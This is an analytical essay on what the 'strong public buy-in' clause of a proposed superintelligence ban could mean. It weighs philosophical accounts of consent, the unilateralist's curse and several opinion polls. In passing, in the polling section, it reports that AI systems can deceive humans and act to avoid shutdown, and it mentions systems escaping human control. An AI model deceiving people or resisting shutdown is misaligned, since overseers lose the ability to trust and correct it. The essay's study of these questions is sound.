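If the purpose of public assent is permission or choice, the public condition is a legitimacy criterion, and meeting it gives a developer the right to proceed whatever the level of risk. If the purpose is error-checking, it is a safety criterion, and meeting it is evidence that the risk is low, or itself lowers the risk. The difference matters most once a developer has convinced the scientists, because a second safety criterion then adds little, while people can still refuse permission or not want superintelligence at all.

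### What signatories have said

In Hardin's press release, Bengio asks for the public to have a stronger say in "decisions that will shape our collective future" and treats this as separate from the scientific work on safety. He therefore probably doesn't see public assent as a second safety check.

Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, complains in the same release that no AI developer "has been asking humanity if this is OK". That wording treats public assent as permission. He says the Institute did ask, but it polled only Americans, about 4% of humanity. He also distinguishes what the public wants from what scientists think is safe, which better fits the idea of assent as a choice. Tegmark made a similar distinction in the debate that Shapira transcribes, saying that rejecting the Statement means letting companies build superintelligence without any consensus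 that they can control it "or that people even want it".

Kokotajlo, whom thezvi quotes, remembers a less high-minded view at OpenAI, that the company had to "sell the public on AGI" or the public would stop it. On this view, public support is a practical necessity. This is one former employee's memory of office talk, but it shows that people inside a leading company thought the public could stop them.

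Some signatories, including Russell and Jon Wolfsthal, mention only safety. Wolfsthal, formerly of the US National Security Council, wants developers to know that a system can't escape human control before they release it. Nobody in the release argues that public assent would catch experts' mistakes, although that is arguably the best reason to support the clause for someone who cares only about survival.

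### Permission to impose a risk

McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, starts by observing that people may impose some risks on others only with their consent, and other risks without it. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but a driver doesn't need consent from every pedestrian. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, similarly contrasts dangers that people mostly choose, such as a fatty diet, with dangers that fall on a whole society, such as a liquefied-gas plant. Superintelligence is the second kind of danger, since nobody could opt out of it.

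Philosophers have struggled to say which risks require consent. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how likely a violation of someone's rights must be before risking it is itself a violation. If any chance counts, nobody may drive, because every driver might hit someone. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* contrasts a one-in-ten chance of running over a pedestrian, which is intuitively unacceptable, with a one-in-a-billion chance, which is fine, and reports that nobody has found a credible way to derive a limit in between. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) says that many philosophers think people have some right not to be put at risk by others, but that attempts to spell out this right run into "notorious puzzles".

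Sven Ove Hansson's article on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives part of an answer. Everyone has a right not to be put in danger by others, but a fair exchange of risks and benefits can override it. For example, Ann may drive past Ben's house because Ben may drive past hers, and both gain from living in a place with cars.

By this test, anyone building superintelligence today would need permission. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, which is closer to the risk of Russian roulette than to that of traffic. The answer is less clear for a project that met the one-in-10,000 limit in the draft claim about OpenAI. Even if the disaster killed everyone, each person's chance of dying in it would be below one in 10,000. Traffic kills about 40,000 Americans a year, or roughly one in 8,500, so for any one American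 the project would be about as dangerous as a year of traffic, which nobody asks people to consent to.

The comparison with traffic has limits. The exchange would be lopsided, because the developer's shareholders would collect much of the profit and other people would get no freedom to endanger them in return. The deaths would also come all at once and leave nobody to rebuild, which most people would consider far worse than the same number of deaths spread over centuries.

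A regulator could add up the benefits and harms without asking the public. *Risk Ethics* calls this the collectivist principle: a risk to one person is acceptable if it brings a greater benefit to that person or to others. Under the rival individualist principle, the benefit has to go to the person at risk. A healthy 20-year-old might gain little from cancer drugs developed by a superintelligence and stand to lose sixty years of life if the system caused a catastrophe. The individualist principle protects her, but it also lets her block drugs that millions of patients need.

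*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) locates the wrong of imposing a risk in one party's unchecked power over another's safety. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at the self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained that nobody had asked the family if they wanted to join the company's "beta test". The boy was unharmed, but on this account the company still wronged the family, because it could decide how safe their street was and they had no say. Such power is worst when its holder can use it at will and with impunity. A company that could release a superintelligence whenever it liked would have that power at will, and it would also have impunity if the release killed everyone who could hold it accountable.

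This account supports some kind of public control, but not necessarily a poll. Public hearings, court appeals and a legislature that can cancel a permit would all limit the developer's power. They might do so better than a survey with 70% approval, since a survey gives nobody a way to object later.

Could a panel of honest experts give permission on everyone's behalf? *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers the related question of who should choose the rules that AI systems follow. It argues that supporters of democracy must show both that a democratic procedure would justify imposing those rules on people and that a panel of experts could not. One possible argument draws on the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view, summarised in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), that institutions must treat people as equals in ways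 those people can recognise. This argument doesn't require doubting expertise, since an engineer may know the odds of a disaster much better than a bus driver does without knowing any better whether the bus driver ought to accept them.

### Dissenters, foreigners and the unborn

If 70% of American adults gave permission, about 80 million others would not have given it, and in medicine one patient's consent never counts for another. Hansson explains that societies can't simply require everyone to agree, because any resident could then forbid everyone else to drive in her town. People would keep blocking one another, producing what he calls "a society of stalemates".

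Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to under ideal conditions. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing what position they would have in it, and thought they would make its worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi thought they would maximise average welfare, because each would have an equal chance of being anyone. People following Rawls's rule would probably refuse a gamble in which the worst outcome is everyone's death, while people following Harsanyi's would accept if the benefits were large enough. The answer therefore depends on the philosopher's assumptions, and philosophers can reach it without asking the actual public. Hansson doubts that this method helps with real risks at all.

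A majority can give authorisation. People who lose a fair vote usually have to accept the result, partly because they had an equal say and partly because they can try again at the next election. The second reason fails if the result might kill them. This is a good argument for requiring more than 51%, and for reading the word "strong" in the Statement as such a requirement.

Permission from Americans also isn't permission from the other 96% of the people at risk. A world poll would be the most direct remedy, but people in a dictatorship may be afraid to answer honestly. A treaty would be more practical, and governments routinely accept risks on behalf of their citizens. But some governments don't represent their citizens, and if every government had to ratify the treaty, any one of them could block the project for reasons unrelated to safety.

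Children and people not yet born can't vote. About 2.4 billion people are under 18, and they would live with the result longest. Conventional risk analysis also tends to give less weight to future harms. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death a century from now counts for about a nineteenth of a death today. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk assessment*, gives discounting as an example of a technique that can assume an answer to the question of future generations' rights. Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations and can advise and criticise public bodies, but can't overrule them.

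A representative of future people would probably urge caution. Waiting 30 years for superintelligence would make little difference to someone born in 2150, while extinction would prevent anyone from being born then. Waiting would hurt people who are ill now, who have the strongest claim against the ban and can vote.

So nobody could ever obtain permission in the strict sense. A weaker form is achievable, in which a large, well-informed majority agrees, other governments have a real say, and somebody argues for the people who can't argue for themselves.

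### A check on mistaken optimists

The case for using public assent to check for errors rests on the unilateralist's curse and requires no theory of rights. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose that several people could each do something that affects everybody, and that each will do it if they think it serves the common good. Some will overestimate its value and others will underestimate it, but only one has to act, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone. In 1859 many people could have released rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, who thought a few "could do little harm", released a dozen or two, and rabbits became a hated pest there.

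Suppose that five AI developers are considering a harmful project, and that each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as good. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. If they go ahead only when at least three of the five approve, the chance of a mistake is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

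or just under 1%. The gap widens as more developers become able to act.

| Developers | At least one goes ahead | A majority approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.86% |
| 11 | 69% | 0.03% |

None of these developers is greedy or reckless. Real ones also have money at stake, which makes matters worse.

A careful developer could correct for the curse without a vote. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, four developers should each act only if the project looks better than neutral by at least one standard deviation of their typical error. Voting is simpler, because this correction requires each developer to know how many rivals there are and how large everyone's errors tend to be. Bostrom and colleagues concede that real people will seldom manage it.

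So far this is an argument for a vote among developers, and Bostrom and colleagues concentrate on votes among those who are able to act. But they point out that such votes can exclude people who never developed the ability to act because they thought the project was a bad idea, which biases the vote towards enthusiasts. This problem applies strongly to AI. The founders of the leading AI companies chose to spend their careers building very powerful AI, so a vote among five of them would include only people who already favoured building it. The paper mentions extending the vote to everyone affected but leaves open whether to do so.

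The public probably knows little about whether a safety case is sound. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* cites the work of Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who argues that a diverse group deliberating together can outperform individual experts. That may well be true of a jury that spends weeks on a question, but it is much less plausible for people who briefly answer a pollster's questions.

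Even a poor judge can be useful as a second check, though. Suppose the experts would wrongly approve a dangerous system 5% of the time and the public 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and both must approve, a dangerous system gets through only 1.5% of the time. But safe systems are also rejected more often. If the experts would approve a safe system 90% of the time and the public 60%, both approve it only 54% of the time. For most products that would be a terrible tradeoff. It may be a good one for a machine that could kill everyone, because developers can apply again after a wrongful rejection, while extinction is permanent.

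All this depends on the public's errors being independent of the experts'. If people just repeat what the experts say, the 1.5% goes back up to 5%. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* describes the same problem in a population where 90% of people take their opinions from one guru. Support that a developer had bought with advertising would be worse still, since it would reflect the judgement of the company the check is supposed to restrain.

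The curse also works in reverse when anyone can block a project. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, whom the underworld would release if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed dead. If ten countries all have to approve a safe system, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as dangerous, the chance that all ten approve is only 35%. Error-checking is therefore a reason to prefer majority decisions both to vetoes and to letting each country decide separately. If five countries could each license a harmful project, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, the chance that at least one licensed it would again be 41%.

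The best objection is that lone actors have often been right historically, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman and others, and concludes that a general rule of conformity would slow progress.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains why the curse usually does little damage. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because somebody will probably catch the problem during the years of trials that follow. Armstrong thinks the curse matters mainly for small chances of enormous harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three. This seems right. If Ellsberg had been wrong,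 the country would have survived, and others could have tried to repair the damage.

### Safe but unwanted

A superintelligence could obey its owners perfectly and still leave most people worse off. Tegmark shares the populists' fear that everyone would end up living on handouts. In Hardin's press release, the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" because controllable tools could deliver the benefits more reliably.

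Ball shares more of this worry than his opposition to the Statement suggests. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that AI is overwhelmingly likely to raise economic output, but that it isn't obvious that human wellbeing and agency would survive by default. He described a possible future in which AI does nearly all the mental work. A few people collect fees because they control a chokepoint, such as lawyers whom courts still require to appear in person, and everyone else gets by on caring for one another in something like a gift economy. This could happen without any machine disobeying anyone. He compared it to the invention of farming, which by some measures, such as height and bone density, left people less healthy than hunter-gatherers for a very long time. (Historians dispute this, as he acknowledged.)

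Scientists have no special authority over whether people should want a future with superintelligence. Public assent can mean permission to take the risk of disaster, or a choice about whether to live alongside such a machine. As the risk falls towards zero, there is less to permit, but people have just as much reason to make that choice.

Whether people assent may depend on the terms. Someone might refuse a superintelligence owned by OpenAI's shareholders but accept the same machine if every citizen received a share of its income. People would therefore need to know who will own it, control it and be paid. The developer would have to ask again if it later changed those terms.

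A reader of Mowshowitz's blog objected that no technology, "from fire to the printing press" to mobile phones, has ever met the Statement's two conditions, because each one set off a panic. Opinion of a technology before it exists can be a bad guide to what people will think later. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans thought test-tube babies were against God's will. After the first one was born in 1978, more than half said they would use the method if they needed it. But people who disliked test-tube babies could decline to have one, and people who dislike phones can more or less live without them, whereas nobody could opt out of a world with superintelligence. People also couldn't try it for a few years and then give it up, although their experience with weaker AI should give them some idea of what they are being offered.

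Choice is also the purpose most compatible with what Kokotajlo heard at OpenAI. Companies may try to change what people want, as they do with cars and holidays, if they tell the truth, but the rules for permission are stricter. A surgeon who plays down the danger of an operation hasn't obtained consent, even if the patient signs happily. Likewise, a campaign that promised cures and left out the risk would not produce valid permission.

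### A clause that holds a coalition together

The clause may also have been included because it made people more willing to sign. A commenter on *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, who had quietly circulated the Statement before its launch, praised the strategy of revising a text until no signatory has a major objection. The Center for AI Safety calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. A sentence about safety alone would have appealed less to people mainly worried about work or human dignity, whereas "strong public buy-in" gave them a condition of their own. This explanation is an inference, because nobody has published the drafts or explained when the clause was added.

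A judge can't determine from a drafter's motive what would satisfy the clause, but the motive suggests caution about reading it narrowly. If a regulator decided that public buy-in was only a check on the scientists, the clause would no longer address the concerns of people who signed because they were worried about jobs.

### When scientists and the public disagree

In one hypothetical case, 97% of the experts accept OpenAI's safety case, but 60% of the public still oppose lifting the prohibition. In another, advertisements promising cures have won over 75% of the public, but only half of the experts accept the safety case.

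| Purpose of public assent | Experts satisfied, public opposed | Public in favour, experts unconvinced |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Ban stays, unless the remaining risk is small enough to impose without consent | Ban stays, because supporters can't accept the risk for everyone else |
| Error-checking | Regulator looks into the public's objections, and may lift the ban if they reveal no danger | Ban stays |
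| Choice | Ban stays | Ban stays, because people wanted a safe machine and nobody can yet offer one |
| Coalition | Ban stays, or many signatories lose what they signed for | Ban stays, or the security-minded signatories do |

Whichever purpose public assent serves, the prohibition should stay while the experts are unconvinced. A free people's willingness to gamble doesn't justify lifting it, because the 75% in favor would also be risking the lives of the other 25%, of their children and of nearly everyone abroad. Many of us think dying patients should be free to take experimental drugs with little evidence behind them, but a patient who does so risks only her own life.

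The purposes call for different rules when the experts are satisfied and the public is not. The Statement would keep the ban in place, since it requires both conditions, but a legislator turning it into law would have to decide how much power to give the public. If the public's job is to catch errors, a right to be heard would be enough. The regulator might have to wait six months and answer every serious objection in writing, and could then lift the ban. If the decision belongs to the public, the public needs a veto it can use without giving reasons. Regulators of gene editing, whaling and modified crops have all faced splits between experts and the public.

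The signatories' statements mostly support treating public assent as a veto. Bengio, Aguirre and Tegmark all talk as if the public is entitled to decide, and the press release criticizes companies for proceeding without "broad public consent". Error-checking is a useful side effect of asking people, but treating it as the main purpose would be odd when none of these signatories mentions it.

### Jobs, and the case for filtering public opinion

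Ball's main objection to giving the public a veto is that people might use it to block a safe system. He feared, for example, that a panel of unions and other interested parties might block a useful model that displaced some workers. He also thinks people misjudge job losses. The commentator Matt Walsh had warned that AI would destroy five million American jobs in ten years, and Ball thought this would be an extremely good outcome, because the economy creates and destroys millions of jobs every year. The figures support him, since American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million people a year, and an extra half a million would be hard to notice.

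Most of those 20 million people find other work, however. They might not if a machine could do every job better and more cheaply, and the Statement's definition of superintelligence comes close to describing such a machine. Ball's own account of the gift economy gives a worker a good reason to vote no. His objection is strong for an AI that replaces some workers, but much weaker for one that could replace nearly all of them.

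Tegmark replied that whether AI should have to meet any safety standards is a separate question from what those standards should be. A legislature can require standards and keep the list short. The single requirement he would start with concerns overthrowing the government, so it gives no grounds for a complaint about jobs.

This works well as a defence of the consensus condition, because a regulator can tell scientists which harms to consider. It doesn't work for the public condition, because voters have no such list of harms and nobody can instruct them to ignore the effect on their wages. Ball remarked at the end of the debate that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself, and on this point he was right.

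A defender of the public condition has to make the bolder claim that people are entitled to refuse a machine because it would take their jobs. If the decision belongs to them, the condition is working as intended when they refuse for that reason. Their refusal also gives the developer something to negotiate about. McCarthy observes that people who impose a risk sometimes owe compensation to those it harms, and a developer could offer some in advance, such as a guaranteed income paid from the machine's profits. If most people still refused, that would show their objection was about more than money.

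Ball's other argument is constitutional. He said the American founders were "deeply distrustful of raw democratic impulse", so they made new laws hard to pass and relied on deliberative bodies to balance popular will. He meant this as a warning against giving a government new powers over AI, and it also applies to enacting the prohibition, which Congress would have to pass.

The founders' filters are a weaker argument against the public condition, because they mostly stop things from happening. Thirteen states can block an amendment to the US Constitution, and the thirteen least populous have less than 5% of the country's people. A rule that forbids an irreversible step until a large majority wants it is similar in spirit.

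Ball has a point about impulse. A single poll taken the week after a round of layoffs, or after an AI cures a famous disease, would be a poor basis for a permanent decision. Sweden's constitution has a simple remedy. Parliament can normally amend it only by voting for the same change twice, with a general election in between.

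## Measuring public assent

The Future of Life Institute published an opinion poll alongside the Statement, and two of its figures, 64% and 95%, have been widely cited. They are fairly good evidence that Americans dislike how companies are developing AI, but much weaker evidence about whether people would ever allow superintelligence to be developed.

### The poll behind the 64%

The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results, with a margin of error of 2.2 points.

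Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" that was close to the Statement's definition of superintelligence. Its examples of what such AI could do included inventing new technologies, designing better AI and planning well enough to outmanoeuvre human organisations. Respondents also read that many researchers think such systems could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts. The description ended with supporters' expectations of enormous benefits and critics' warnings of extreme risks. Respondents also rated six benefits and six risks as reasons for or against building it. If the firm asked its questions in the order they appear in its report, people had thought about human extinction before they gave their overall view, which may have made them more cautious.

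| Answer about superhuman AI | Share | The firm's label |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% | Not bought in |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% | Not bought in |
| Answers between the two camps | 16% | Ambiguous |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% | Bought in |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | Bought in |
| Everyone else, presumably unsure | about 4% | None |

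(The 11% and the 4% come from subtracting the published figures.)

The 64% is the sum of the first two rows. Only 34% took something like the Statement's position, that the ban should end when a condition is met. The other 30% wanted no exit condition. The sum is a fair count of people who oppose building superintelligence now, but it is misleading to attribute the exit condition to all of them. Hardin's press release did so when it gave 64% as the share who would wait for "scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable". Fortune (2025) reported that 64% wanted to wait until the technology was "provably safe and controllable", and thezvi described the figure as agreement with the Statement. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the Institute, reported the two groups separately.

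"Scientific agreement" was also added later. The highlights in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describe the 64% accurately, but further down, the page replaces waiting for proof of safety with waiting for scientists to agree. According to the pollster, the answer people chose was about confirming safety and did not mention scientists.

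Tegmark said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This figure comes from the fifth row and counts everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible". It includes people who would let companies build superintelligence through normal business processes, as well as people with no opinion.

The Institute also treats the 5% as the only supporters of fast, unregulated development, but another question in the same survey suggests that the true share is higher. When respondents rated several approaches one at a time, 39% of those who knew least about AI supported unrestricted development. That group made up 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone are nearly 6% of all adults. Among people who work in AI, support was 52%. Respondents could support more than one approach, and many did. Slow, heavily regulated development was supported by 73%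 of adults and an immediate pause by 64%, so at least 37% supported both.

The firm counted people as "bought in" if they chose either of the two most permissive answers, which gives 16% for superhuman AI. For expert-level AI the figure is 17%, although the report's executive summary gives "just under 1-in-10". The 16% measures support under present conditions, whereas the Statement's test of "strong public buy-in" applies after scientists agree, so it does not show progress towards meeting that test. As a rough guess, if everyone in the 34% accepted the scientists' word and nobody else changed their mind, about 50% would be in favour. If the ambiguous group joined them, support would reach 66%, with a third of the country still unpersuaded.

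### Do people who know more object less?

To test knowledge of AI, Bryson Gillette asked respondents which of 16 things it can already do. Among those who got at least 12 right, 72% were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who got seven or fewer right. Companies might hope that opposition will fade as people learn about AI, but this result suggests it may not.

Other measures of familiarity point the opposite way. Of the people who were bought in, 36% described their own knowledge as advanced or expert and 42% used AI tools every day. These figures and the test results can both be right, because people can use AI often or feel confident about it without doing well on a test. The test also favours worried people, because some of its correct answers, such as that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, are reasons for concern to anyone who knows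 them.

Trust matters more for the public condition, since people would have to believe the scientists. Respondents most wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, with national regulators close behind and technology companies fourth. Britain's science department, DSIT, found that 73% of British adults want scientists to take an active part in policy debates. But one in five Americans in the Institute's poll trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. This answer was most common among people who were not bought in, so a scientific consensus would have the least influence on those who would have to change their minds.

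### What people prefer when they have to choose

Someone who supports a ban in one survey may prefer another option when a forced-choice question makes them pick between stated alternatives. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is based largely on such questions, which the institute put to 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It recruited them through opt-in web panels and reports a margin of error of 4.2 points. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the questions.

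| Question | First answer | Second answer | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it? | Agree 82% | Disagree 8% | 10% |
| Temporary ban, or no regulation? | Ban 63% | No regulation 17% | 19% |
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation? | Standards 78% | No regulation 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards, or a temporary ban? | Standards 66% | Ban 21% | 13% |

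The ban's wording was nearly identical in both questions, yet 63% supported it when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was standards. The 42-point difference is ten times the margin of error. The institute found a similar but smaller drop for a local ban on new data centers, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative was a data center with safety rules. It concludes that support for the AI ban is "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition".

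That seems mostly right, but the questions favoured standards. The standards option required companies to prevent AI from "evading human control", so it appeared to offer the main benefit of a ban without the ban. At least 48% of voters (82 + 66 − 100) both agreed that companies should wait until they can show control and preferred standards to a ban. Those views are consistent if the voters assumed the standards would guarantee control. Nobody told them that the standards might fail, although the institute's report notes that researchers regard reliable shutdown as an open problem. No option in these questions mentioned a drawback, either.

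The ban offered to voters was also broader than the Statement's, covering every system more powerful than existing ones rather than only superintelligence. It would end once research had proved such systems safe, with no separate requirement for public buy-in. A voter could reject this ban and still support the Statement.

The 82% figure has a different weakness. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when the only alternative is to disagree, and this statement didn't mention anything they would have to give up.

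Both sponsors have a stake in the debate. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for the prohibition, and its headline figure shows public support for one. The AI Policy Institute was founded in 2023 to press for government oversight of AI, and its survey found that a majority favoured oversight. Neither result looks invented. We can criticise the second survey in such detail only because its sponsor published every question.

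### Independent and foreign polls

Pollsters without a campaign to support have found similar attitudes. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered Americans four views on what AI companies should do. Of those surveyed, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted companies to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. Quinnipiac also asked whether companies should meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said they should.

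*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53% of Republicans.

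Support for a ban looks higher when a poll offers no milder option. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports strong support for the bill, but the headline figure doesn't show how many of those voters would prefer safety standards. Bryson Gillette polled on the subject again in late September 2026. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over it. The 58% doesn't show a fall from 64%, because the firm asked a different question of a different group.

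Outside the United States, the clearest results come from Britain. Perrigo (2025), in *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*, reported on a YouGov poll there. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* reports that 60% of the 2,344 adults surveyed favoured banning the development of such AI and 87% wanted developers to prove that systems are safe before release. ControlAI, the campaign group that commissioned the poll, has since published *2025 Poll Results* (2025), in which 73% of respondents wanted to halt the quick development of superintelligence.

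More recent foreign surveys mostly concern ordinary AI. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), part of an Australian campaign for safe AI, found that the options offered affected people's answers, as in America. Australians preferred a balance between safety and innovation, but when the pollster removed that option, 69% chose strict rules over minimal ones. Wealth Professional's *Canadians back tougher AI oversight but doubt governments can keep pace* (2026) summarizes in its title the main results of an Angus Reid survey of 1,803 adults. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that half of Americans think AI already harms society, compared with 35% of continental Europeans. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, over 40% gave a neutral answer or didn't know whether AI was a good thing.

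### The question nobody has asked

None of these pollsters asked whether people would let a developer proceed once scientists agreed that it was safe, which is what the public condition depends on. A question for OpenAI's hypothetical application might read as follows, with invented terms:

> The law bans building AI that is much better than every human at almost all mental tasks. OpenAI wants permission to build such a system. Of 400 independent experts who studied its plan, 380 agree that the chance of a disaster is below one in 10,000. A disaster means more than a million deaths, or a system that nobody can shut down. The other 20 think the danger is much greater. The system might find cures for many diseases, and it might also take over most people's jobs. OpenAI would own it and pay a fifth of the profits to the public. Which is closest to your view?
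>
> - Let OpenAI build it on these terms.
> - Keep the ban for now and decide again in five years.
> - Keep the ban for good.
> - Don't know.

Only the first answer counts as assent. Keeping the second and third answers separate prevents anyone from merging "not yet" with "never", as happened with the 64% figure. Half the respondents should see the answers in reverse order, since some people pick whichever comes first.

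The pollster could also randomly vary the number of experts who agree, telling some respondents that 240 of the 400 do and others 320, 380 or 396. If support were the same in all four groups, people would be deciding for reasons unrelated to scientific agreement, such as jobs or distrust of OpenAI. Varying the share of profits would show whether better terms increase support. One in 10,000 is hard to picture, so another group could read that each person's risk would be roughly that of dying in American traffic in a year.

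Pollsters could run this survey now as a hypothetical. The results would provide a baseline, though people are poor at predicting how they will react to events. The Argument warned, when discussing its own polling, that opinion can move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real.

### A town that had to decide

People can answer a pollster carelessly because nothing happens as a result. Canada recently sought public assent for a decision that depended on it. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the country's nuclear companies fund, needed a place to bury spent fuel and promised to build only where it had an informed and willing host. Much like the Statement's drafters, it set no percentage for the "compelling demonstration of willingness" it required, and each community chose its own test.

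Ignace, a town of about 1,200 people in northwestern Ontario, began looking into the project in 2010. Its residents voted in April 2024. Of the 640 who took part, 495 (77%) said yes, 133 said no and 12 abstained. The council formally declared the town willing that July. South Bruce, a farming municipality in southern Ontario that was competing for the same project, voted in October and said yes by 1,604 to 1,526, or 51.2%. Both places were willing under the rules, but few people would call the second result strong. The organisation chose the site near Ignace a month later.

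Ignace had 14 years to decide and could have withdrawn at any point before it committed. It knew the terms, which included payments of about C$170 million over several decades. Opponents called the payments a bribe, and supporters saw them as fair compensation for a lasting burden. A vote on superintelligence would produce the same argument over any share of the profits offered to voters.

Deciding whom to ask was difficult even for a project at a single physical site. The site is about 40 kilometres west of Ignace, and some smaller settlements closer to it had no vote like Ignace's. It is also in the traditional territory of the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, whose members voted in November 2024. The Nation agreed to detailed studies of the site but made clear that it had not yet approved the project. That kind of assent would suit a developer that builds in stages, because people could agree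 to the next stage without agreeing to the final one.

The comparison fails because superintelligence could endanger everyone, including people who never agreed to the risk. Ignace volunteered, other towns declined, and a resident who hated the result could move away.

### Referendums, legislatures and assemblies

A referendum on superintelligence would give every adult an equal say, and its result would have more authority than any survey. Switzerland has held national votes on genetically modified crops. The United States has no procedure for a national referendum, so Congress would have to create one or rely on state votes. Voters can only accept or reject a proposal as worded, which gives whoever writes it considerable power. The AI Policy Institute's results show how much the alternative offered to a ban matters.

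Legislators can negotiate the terms for lifting a prohibition, hear witnesses and change the law again later. But their votes are a poor measure of public opinion on a single subject, because people elect them for their positions on many. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans said they wanted independent safety standards, but Congress has not passed a law requiring them. If legislators can ignore a majority that large when it wants caution, their vote to lift a ban wouldn't prove that the public wanted it lifted.

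A citizens' assembly is a group of up to a few hundred people, chosen largely by lot, who study a question for weeks or months before voting on it. In 2004, British Columbia convened an assembly of 160 residents, who spent most of a year studying the province's voting system and voted 146 to 7 for a new one. The proposal failed in a 2005 referendum because 57.7% of voters supported it and the government required 60%. In a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39%.

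The assembly's 95% support was a reasonable estimate of what British Columbians would think if they all spent a year studying electoral systems, but they were not going to do that. For superintelligence, an assembly could question the experts who disagree, settle the terms and write a fair ballot question. It shouldn't give permission on behalf of people who never chose its members. Permission requires a general vote, and a regulator can use earlier polls to see when holding one would be premature.

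### How much support is strong, and for how long?

British Columbia's 60% is a plausible minimum, but a share of votes cast doesn't show how many people voted. About 64% of eligible Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election. At that turnout, a 60% yes vote would come from 38% of eligible adults. Denmark's constitution addresses this by requiring an amendment's supporters to win the vote and make up at least 40% of the electorate. With American turnout, the Danish rule would require 62.5% of votes cast. That is a sensible reading of "strong", since it demands a clear margin without letting a small minority block approval.

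A 62.5% yes vote would be hard to reach. If 30% of voters would never support lifting the prohibition, it would need support from 89% of everyone else. A two-thirds rule would need 95% of them, which would make the prohibition close to permanent.

Support also has to last, because withdrawing it would be useless once superintelligence exists. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose by 11 points between 2025 and 2026. A developer that applied when opinion was favorable could win a vote that it would have lost a year later. Sweden's practice of deciding twice, with an election in between, would guard against this.

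The choice of countries could reverse the result. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that, in Ipsos surveys covering 30 countries, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 9 in China between 2022 and 2025. An earlier edition put that share at 83% in China and 39% in the United States. If those attitudes carried over to superintelligence, which is far from certain, a single worldwide count could approve a project that most Americans rejected. Requiring a majority in every country would again let any one country veto the project. A regulator could at least ask the same question in all 30 countries and publish the results by country, so that nobody could present American opinion as the world's.

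### Who is doing the persuading?

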